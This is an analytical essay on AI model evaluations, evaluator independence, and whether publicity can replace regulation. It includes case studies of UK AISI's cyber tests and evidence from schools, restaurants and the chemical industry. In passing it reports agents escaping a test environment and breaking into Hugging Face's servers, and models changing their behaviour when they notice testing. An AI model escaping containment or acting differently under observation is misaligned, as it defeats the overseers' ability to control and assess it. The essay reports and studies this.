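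Staff also move between the testing organisations and the AI companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and METR's chief executive worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In the other direction, Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's testing institute before it became CAISI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company. The adviser worries that auditors who share friends and career prospects with the people they audit will want to look reasonable to them.

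Commenters answered that few people understand frontier models and most of those who do have worked on them, just as financial regulators often come from Wall Street. One commenter thought it fairer to judge evaluators by what they do than by whom they used to work with, and considered the fear of losing access a much better criticism. The adviser replied that people hide misbehaviour, so outsiders have to rely on weaker signs such as shared careers. Both points seem right, since shared careers are a good reason to want some evaluators from outside the circle but a poor reason to dismiss a particular finding.

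Leicht also points out that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, which lets opponents say that the campaigners are trying to win business for their friends. He would turn evaluators into ordinary companies with no political mission, working for governments or civil society groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests that AI companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select.

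Government money does not guarantee independence either. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff who reported to the White House.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 concerned contact between OpenAI's staff and the evaluator METR. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

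OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

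The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and he says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information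 about OpenAI's models to the press.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. Any employer might take seriously a matter involving confidential documents and an executive's inbox, and the researchers have a stake in the dispute. But the dispute may have done damage whoever is right. Evaluators need insiders who will explain where to look, and Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. The three researchers' careers also show how small the field is. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, and Wang led a team at UK AISI.

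The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give external auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and that METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

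The fear looks better founded on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could see the company's internal chat, and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to its employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

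*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, places staff inside the company for six weeks. OpenAI approves the people, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it accepts no payment beyond computing costs and equipment. But it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the limits on its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

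These terms partly answer the charge that evaluators give companies a false appearance of independence, because readers will be able to see what limits the company set. But the evaluator still depends on the company for access. Transluce intends to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, on terms the two sides have not settled, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. A legal right of access would address this dependence more directly, even if the law attached no consequences to the results.

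### Clean results that reassure too much

The last worry is that people will read a clean result as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart's limit applies here, since testers who find no dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough. UK AISI's cap on computing, for example, probably lowered Mythos Preview's score. Models can also notice that they are being tested, and Apollo Research reports that this awareness affected their behavior in its joint work with OpenAI.

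A misleading clean result can be worse than no test, even for someone who wants to do the right thing. Take the same payoffs as before (10 for a safe release, −200 for a dangerous one), but suppose that one model in ten is dangerous. Releasing an untested model would then bring −11 on average, so a careful decision-maker holds them all back. Now add a test that wrongly flags 10% of safe models. Its worth depends on how many dangerous models it catches, and on how many people think it catches:

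| Test | What a careful decision-maker does with a model that passes | Average payoff per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Holds it, as there is no test to pass | 0 |
| Catches 80% of dangerous models, as people believe | Releases it | +4.1 |
| Catches 20%, and people know it | Holds it | 0 |
| Catches 20%, but people believe it catches 80% | Releases it | −7.9 |

In the last row, the decision-maker thinks a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, when the real figure is 9%. The weak test does harm only when people overrate it, so honest reporting of a test's limits can prevent most of the harm. UK AISI partly does this by saying that its evaluations are not comprehensive, but a journalist or a minister may drop that caveat.

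The example also works only if someone would have held the model back without the test. A developer that was going to release anyway does not become less cautious by passing it. False assurance is more dangerous when it reaches customers who might have waited, or legislators who might have passed a law. Binding consequences would not fix this and could make it worse, because a clean result would carry more weight if it also counted as legal permission to release.

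A commenter under the LessWrong post took the worry about complacency further. Telling somebody who knows little about AI that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe may make them less afraid, and they may later regret having relaxed. The commenter therefore thought it more cooperative to favour sharing whatever makes people take AI seriously, but admitted that this reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions. Selective sharing would be a bad policy for an evaluator, because one that published only its alarming results would soon have the credibility problem that Leicht describes, and nobody could treat its silence about a model as evidence of anything.

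## The view that results help people other than the developer

The case for compulsion and most criticisms of voluntary testing concern what developers do with results. But Howard's calculation applies to anyone with a decision to make, not only to a hospital that updates its computers after a warning. A telecoms regulator can ask the companies it supervises how they are preparing, a bank can choose a different AI supplier, and a minister can redirect funding or draft a bill. None of them needs the developer's consent, so on this view a test keeps some of its value even if the developer ignores a bad result.

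### What a warning is worth to a defender

In the example of the thousand models, the net benefit stays at 1.6 per model if developers release every model regardless of the test results. Now suppose that the people who run computer networks can prepare for a new model by tightening access, installing updates and rehearsing for a break-in. Preparing uses up 4 units of benefit. If the model turns out to be dangerous, preparation cuts the harm from 200 to 120.

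Without a test, defenders know only that 4% of models are dangerous. Preparing for a model then saves 0.04 × 80, or 3.2 on average, which is less than the cost of 4, so sensible defenders would not prepare. A model with a published flag has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so preparing for it saves 20 on average at the same cost. Defenders would prepare for the 128 flagged models at a cost of 512 and save 2,560 on the 32 that are dangerous. The net gain is 2,048 over the thousand models, or 2.05 per model, even if developers ignore every flag.

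| What happens | Net benefit per model |
|---|---|
| Developers release everything, defenders do nothing | 1.60 |
| Developers release everything, defenders prepare for every model | 0.80 |
| Developers release everything, defenders prepare for flagged models | 3.65 |
| Developers hold back flagged models | 7.04 |

Holding back flagged models adds 5.44 per model, so publication alone gets a little over a third of what a rule would.

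Defenders can also act on much weaker evidence than developers can. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, while the developer in the example, which bears a tenth of the harm, holds back a model only if the chance is above one in three. False alarms are therefore less likely to make defenders stop acting on warnings. The official whose confidence in the testers fell to 23% after five harmless releases would still put the chance that a flagged model is dangerous at about 9%, which is enough to justify preparing.

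This assumes that whoever pays for the preparation also gets the benefit. But when attackers bring down a phone network, the company's customers suffer much of the harm. With these numbers, a defender that bears less than a fifth of the harm would not prepare even after a flag. So defenders can have a milder version of the developer's problem, which is one reason phone networks and banks have regulators.

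### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. The model solved 73% of the expert hacking puzzles and took over the simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. The puzzles came in four grades of difficulty, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the scores on the other three as roughly 95% for the easiest, 85% for apprentice and 93% for practitioner. The model did worse on apprentice puzzles than on the harder practitioner ones, probably because the testers allowed it 2.5 million tokens on the two easier grades and 50 million on the two harder ones.

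UK AISI concluded from these numbers only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself when told to attack and given a way into the network. That left open how it would fare against a well-defended network. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of an industrial plant. That failure is weak evidence that such systems are safe from the model, because it got stuck in the office computers and never reached the industrial part.

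Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April. On 15 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and that, by the institute's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. They asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, and to sign up to a free early-warning service run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security.

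Ofcom, the communications regulator, followed on 21 April with *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), which linked to UK AISI's evaluation and told operators of essential services to assess the risks that frontier models created for them and to act on what they found. ISPreview's *Ofcom asks UK telecoms providers to asses security risks of frontier AI* (2026) reproduces a version sent to telecoms companies. Ofcom later wrote that it had coordinated with UK AISI and the NCSC when it briefed the industries it regulates about Mythos.

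The third document is a joint statement that the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. They warned that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. This was a stronger claim than UK AISI had made about Mythos a month earlier. The statement mentions neither UK AISI nor Mythos, so it is unclear from the text how much the warning drew on UK AISI's test.

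| Document | Does it cite the test? | What it asks of firms | What stands behind the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | Yes | Board attention, Cyber Essentials, the warning service | Nothing; it is an appeal |
| Black for Ofcom, 21 April | Yes, with a link | Assess frontier AI risks and reduce them | Security duties already in force |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, 15 May | No | Informed boards, faster repair of weaknesses, control of suppliers | Operational resilience rules already in force |

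### How the result reached firms that nobody had tested

Ofcom did not need a new law to make its request. Black told operators to act "in line with your security duties and existing regulatory guidance" and to follow a framework that the NCSC had already published. Those duties, which predate Mythos, require measures appropriate to the risk, so what a firm must do can change when the risk does. A phone company that reads Ofcom's letter, leaves its systems unchanged and then suffers an attack will find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the risk.

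The result gained some legal force over phone companies, but not over Anthropic, whose model UK AISI had tested. Even for the phone companies, this was not a binding consequence in the strict sense, because no rule required operators to act on a 73% score or any other. An Ofcom official had to read the evaluation and decide to write to them, and the letter let each operator decide what was appropriate. Ofcom did promise to "take stock of progress" later. *UK telcos face scrutiny over AI cyber risks from Claude Mythos Preview* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that a senior Ofcom official told a conference in Glasgow that the regulator had set out its expectations in writing.

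The financial authorities were more cautious. According to a footnote, their statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations" and only brings existing messages together. On a strict reading, a bank had no obligation on 16 May that it did not have on 14 May. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients not to take much comfort from this, because the regulator would judge their controls against a more demanding threat. It also recommended that firms record their reasons for using or not using AI-based defences and review their contracts with AI providers. The advice on contracts concerns firms as buyers of AI, but it does not go as far as suggesting that a bank refuse a model because of an evaluation. None of the official documents included that request either.

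Conventus Law's *UK revised telecoms security guidance* describes a similar effect in telecoms. It claims that Ofcom's warning about frontier AI "has crystallised into tighter regulation", and describes proposed changes to the regulator's guidance, mainly an overhaul of how companies report security incidents. Ofcom might well have wanted this change without Mythos, so the link to the test is plausible but weak.

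Kendall and Jarvis warned that criminals would go after ordinary companies "of every size, in every sector". Most of those companies have no security regulator, so this route missed them and they received only the appeal.

### What the test added to Anthropic's own warning

Anthropic had said that Mythos was dangerous and had restricted access to it before UK AISI published anything. The ministers might have written the same letter based on the announcement alone.

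In the example of the defenders, if an announcement persuades them that a model has more than about a 19% chance of being dangerous, they will prepare even if the test finds no danger, so the test is worth nothing to them. Anyone who believed Anthropic's announcement was in that position. But there were reasons to be sceptical. The Decoder reported critics who called the restriction overblown and compared it with OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 in 2019. Some thought it was marketing, and others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. An independent test matters most to these sceptics. UK AISI neither sold the model nor competed with it, and its results at least partly supported the restriction.

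If Mythos had done no better than Claude Opus 4.6, its predecessor in the results, ministers would not have needed to be alarmed. Part of the value of testing is that it can reassure people, although this benefit is not visible when the result is bad.

The officials' letters about the result give this view less support. Kendall and Jarvis called the model "substantially" more capable than its predecessors. Six days later, Ofcom's letter said UK AISI had found it "incrementally" more capable. The evaluation reported continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the network attack, so each adverb fits about half of the findings. Neither letter mentions that the simulated network had no active defenders. Yet Black's next sentence called the result "a clear escalation in capability", and Ofcom's request was firmer than the ministers'. The officials seem to have needed to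 know only that the model was more worrying than the last one, which they could have learned from a much cruder test.

The record of earlier tests probably added more than the April test did alone. UK AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, when models managed tasks suited to somebody with less than a year's experience. By 2025, according to the institute, they had begun to complete tasks that typically call for ten years or more. A developer can compare its new model with its last one, but a record that covers several developers can show whether the whole field is improving. A few weeks after Mythos, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, so defenders could no longer treat the danger as limited to one company's models.

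The ministers' four-month figure also came from this record, though it's not clear how. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes UK AISI's published estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months as of November 2025 and, in a February 2026 revision, every 4.7 months. For anyone planning a year ahead, doubling every eight months means models that can handle tasks nearly three times as long, compared with nearly six times at 4.7 months and eight times at four. UK AISI noted that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of the February trend, which may be why the ministers chose the shorter period. The institute would not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

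Advance notice helps defenders only if attackers have to wait, and in April most of them did, since Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 50 companies. The length of that wait depends on how soon a similar model becomes available without restrictions. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. By the following July it reported a narrower gap, though it cautioned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos. A firm that acted on the April result therefore had some months to prepare, but probably not a full year.

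In December, UK AISI returned to the question it had been unable to answer in April. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated network, built in consultation with the NCSC, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newest model succeeded 12 times out of 12. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same performance. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences in a warning published the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

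The December result may be more useful to defenders than the April one. In April, ministers recommended "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". A firm did not need the test to follow that advice, because updates and strong passwords were worth having anyway. The April result could get the attention of boards that should have taken these measures years before. Persuading them this way is legitimate, but it works less well each time. The December result bears on whether a firm that has already done the basics should pay for more, which is a harder choice and one where the firm did not already know the answer.

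### Whether firms changed their defences

The most direct evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, since ministers had asked firms to get certified. DCMS (2026), the government department that now runs cyber policy for businesses, counted 61,430 certificates in the year to 30 June 2026, against 59,090 in the year to 31 March. Firms therefore earned 2,340 more certificates between April and June 2026 than in the same three months of 2025. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 20% growth over the whole year, or an average of about 2,560 extra certificates a quarter. The increase was thus slightly below average in the quarter when ministers, Ofcom and the financial authorities all published warnings, so it does not look like a response to them.

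The figure may have been taken too early, since a firm that started work in May might not have had its certificate by the end of June. But the total is also very small, at about 1% of Britain's 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, and nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals. According to the government, none of the organisations that sought a certificate that year did so because a customer had asked for one. In November the government began offering smaller firms a 75% discount, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), although the April letter had said that for most businesses certification was "neither expensive nor difficult".

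Larger firms responded a little more visibly. By September, more than 140 had signed a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to make security a board responsibility, join the early-warning service and require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers. These commitments closely match what Kendall and Jarvis had asked for. However, 140 is a small number, and a firm can sign the pledge without securing its network.

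Software makers changed much more. In September, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) reported that they had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, when the intelligence agencies of Britain and four allied countries warned about frontier AI. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major providers were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

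Published evaluations probably contributed little to this. Horne said AI was letting people find and repair weaknesses faster, so the companies that improved most did so by using the models. UK AISI staff have done the same on a small scale, spending two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of their research platform for security mistakes. The institute reports that they found and fixed several real ones. It had also published advice on this with the NCSC before its Mythos evaluation appeared. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. Attackers may still gain more from AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use it as freely.

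A software fix also protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC complained in *Cyber chief* (2026) that years of "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reported in November that operators of critical infrastructure still needed to invest much more. Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, describes a survey in which 51% of Members of Parliament thought the country was failing to keep pace with the risk. The survey came from NCC Group, which sells security services, and it measured opinion rather than defences.

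*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise markedly from September and stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. So the April advice had been right, and many organisations had not taken it. Some of those that did may have escaped attack, but attacks that fail for that reason rarely make the news, and no published figure separates the firms that heeded the warning from the rest. Telecoms would be the best sector in which to look for an effect. If Ofcom publishes the findings of its review of the companies it wrote to in April, outsiders could see whether a warning backed by existing duties moved firms more than the ministers' appeal did.

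## The view that publicity can stand in for law

A defender who reads a bad result can strengthen a network but cannot stop the developer from releasing the model. Supporters of publicity think other readers can, because customers may leave a company whose model failed a test, investors may sell its shares, and good engineers may decline to work there. A developer that expects those losses may hold the model back even if no law requires it to. In the example of the thousand models, losing customers worth 3 units was enough to change the developer's decision about a flagged model.

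Governments and trade associations have relied on publicity in other fields for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. The evidence is mixed, and the finding that supporters cite most often has not held up well.

### From a published score to a changed decision

For publicity to work, someone has to publish the result, and readers have to understand it well enough to compare companies. Some of those readers must then care enough to take their money, labour or votes elsewhere, and the developer must anticipate this in time to change its plans.

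Suppose that publication, understanding and caring each happen 90% of the time, independently of one another. The possible loss of 3 units then has an expected value of about 2.2. The developer gains 2.5 by releasing the flagged model, so it releases. The possible loss would have to be about 3.4 to stop it. If holding the model also means losing customers to a rival, so that releasing beats holding by 7.5, the possible loss would have to exceed the entire 10 units the developer earns from a safe release.

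Publication of AI evaluations often depends on the developer, whose terms may limit what an external evaluator can publish, as OpenAI's did with Transluce. Government testers also withhold results, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

Published results are also hard to interpret. A purchasing manager who learns that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of UK AISI's expert hacking puzzles cannot tell whether that is a lot. Even ministers and Ofcom described that test in different terms. Comparing companies is harder still, because a score depends on how much computing power the evaluator used, and two evaluators rarely use the same amount or set the same tasks.

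Even a customer who understands the result may have no reason to mind. Someone who eats in a dirty restaurant may get ill, but a company that buys a model that is good at breaking into networks is unlikely to be the victim of the break-in. It may even prefer that model, since the same skill helps its engineers find weaknesses in their own software. Leicht similarly complained that a frightening result advertises the developer's product as powerful. In the example, the loss of 3 could become a gain.

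Customers are more likely to care about tests of safeguards than tests of dangerous capabilities. A bank doesn't want strangers to talk its website's chatbot into giving dangerous advice under the bank's name. So publicity probably has a better chance of improving a model's refusals than of stopping the release of a model with dangerous capabilities.

Publicity can influence a developer through its staff and through voters, even if they are not its customers. Few people can build frontier models, so a developer would struggle to replace its best researchers if they left. Voters can influence a company too, but mostly through legislators, and publicity that works this way leads to a law instead of replacing one.

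### Schools with and without consequences

American schools allow an unusually direct comparison between publishing results and acting on them. In the 1990s many states began publishing each school's standardised test results. Some only published the results, a system researchers call a report card, while others also attached consequences to them. The number of states with either system rose from 12 in 1996 to 39 by 2000.

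Hanushek and Raymond (2004), in *Does School Accountability Lead to Improved Student Performance?*, used these different starting dates to estimate the effect of each kind of system. They measured how much a year group's scores rose between fourth and eighth grade on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of pupils in each participating state, and asked whether a state's gains grew after its system came into force. The data covered 348 gains across 42 states. They controlled for adults' education, school spending, the mix of pupils, and changes in the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the test. States did not use the national test to judge schools, so a school could not easily improve its result by drilling pupils for the state's own exam.

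Hanushek and Raymond found that four years of a school accountability system with consequences added 3.3 points to a state's test-score gain, an improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation for white pupils. Report cards alone added 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that reporting results has "minimal impact" by itself and that the gains came from the consequences.

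This is good evidence for binding rules, but it is less decisive than it looks. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly −2.5 to +4 points for the effect of report cards, so report cards could have as large an effect as consequences. The difference between the two systems is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. Hanushek and Raymond found no significant difference in earlier work that did not separate pupils by race.

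Later research suggests that consequences improve school results on average. *Incentives, information, and ideals* describes earlier reviews which largely agree that school accountability raised achievement, but finds it still unclear what makes teachers and other staff change their behaviour. Test-based accountability has critics at the National Research Council, which advises the US government. In *The NRC Judges Test-Based Accountability*, Hanushek replied that even a flawed system could bring gains worth trillions of dollars.

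Parents cannot change schools as easily as a business changes its software supplier, and a public school does not lose profits when it performs badly. The comparison with schools may therefore understate how much publicity would affect a company that can lose customers.

### A grade in the restaurant window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card showing the result of their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and a lower score appeared as a number. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but restaurants had not had to show customers the scores.

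Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied more than 13,000 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Where the law required display, inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for two changes in how inspectors awarded points. Before the cards, restaurants that improved their hygiene did not earn more. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7% at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20%.

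The county contained 88 self-governing cities, which could decide whether to make display compulsory. For some months, many restaurants therefore received a card but did not have to put it in the window. Scores at these restaurants rose too, by 3.9%. An economic theory predicts this. If buyers can check a claim about quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller will publish its score. The next best will then publish as well, to avoid being taken for a worse one, and so on until only the worst sellers are silent and buyers treat silence as a bad score. Jin and Leslie were cautious about counting their result as support for the theory, because restaurants may have been preparing for their city to make display compulsory.

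The absence of a published test result reveals little about an AI model. Testing takes time and money, and a developer can have an innocent reason to avoid it. While the White House was asking companies to keep new models from UK AISI, a buyer who saw no UK AISI result could not have concluded that the developer was hiding a problem.

The fall in hospital admissions made Los Angeles's restaurant grading famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials and commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the adoption debates they could identify. Ho and colleagues had set out to build on that result for a randomised trial in Seattle. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added cases of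 illness that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

The longer record shows that before Los Angeles introduced its cards, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main source seems to have been contamination at a single egg ranch. By 1998 cases were falling across the region. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by about 41% that year, against about 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties, it estimated the same improvement from grading, although none of them had changed its policy. When they added a term that the model needed but had left out, and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

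In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, noting that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have improved restaurants nearby. Ho and colleagues had tested for such an effect and found no significant evidence of it. It would also be odd for a Los Angeles rule to help Orange County twice as much as Los Angeles, so the outbreak seems the better explanation.

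This also weakens the evidence that kitchens became cleaner. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may start to mark generously, so Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to show that the improvement was real. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue and offered no reason to doubt them. There is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades with their spending and that grades then improved, but it is much less certain that food became safer.

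Publicity in Los Angeles also worked alongside the law. An ordinance required restaurants to display the card, inspectors came at random times, and the county closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had an infestation. In AI terms, Los Angeles had a duty to test, a duty to publish, and a threshold below which a restaurant had to close. The cards gave restaurants above that threshold a reason to do better than the minimum.

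Grades have done less in some other markets. Ho and colleagues mention a study of nursing-home report cards in which patients chose better homes only slightly more often. Another study found that school grades affected house prices at first, but that the effect shrank because the grades fluctuated so much. A third concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good, because hospitals became more selective about their patients. AI developers can be selective too, by choosing which model to hand over and which tests to allow.

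The way a result is displayed also affects whether people act on it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. Adding a plain alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor conditions cut intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a warning on the page where a business chooses a model. At present a buyer would have to find and read the evaluator's technical report.

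### The chemical industry's promise

Unlike the Los Angeles restaurants, which could not refuse inspection, frontier developers in Britain and the United States mostly can, and they offer the public a promise instead. The American chemical industry made a similar promise in 1989, when its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care.

The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the industry's code, which had more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company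 set its own targets, graded its own progress and reported to the industry association once a year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the code.

King and Lenox could check independently because federal law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and compared members of the programme with other companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that allowed for lasting differences between companies. King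 and Lenox therefore warned against claiming that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped.

King and Lenox suspected that the code had worked as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Instead, a heavy polluter could show its good intentions by pointing to the same code as every other signatory. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, but companies outside the programme accounted for the acceleration. King and Lenox thought the code might have drawn attention to the companies that had not signed it.

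Two later studies of the programme up to 2001 used other companies' records and corrected in other ways for the fact that members chose to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year per hundred plants, though a different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66.

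Both results can be true. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company that shares good practice with its competitors may therefore adopt the parts that protect itself. If AI developers are similar, a voluntary code would do more to keep a model from deleting its owner's files than to keep it from helping a stranger build a weapon. This is only one interpretation of two studies, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others find them useless or worse.

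Responsible Care tests a promise without penalties, not publicity alone. But anyone could have looked up how much each plant polluted, and the companies with the worst figures still found it worthwhile to join. King and Lenox had to do a good deal of work to turn the raw reports into a fair comparison, and few customers or neighbours would have done the same. They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and impose sanctions. The industry moved partway in this direction in 2005, when, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme made independent certification compulsory.

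Legal pressure seems to make promises more reliable, though the kind of pressure matters. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with clean-air law. The plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a bad record were significantly less likely to keep it, so self-regulation worked worst at the plants that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

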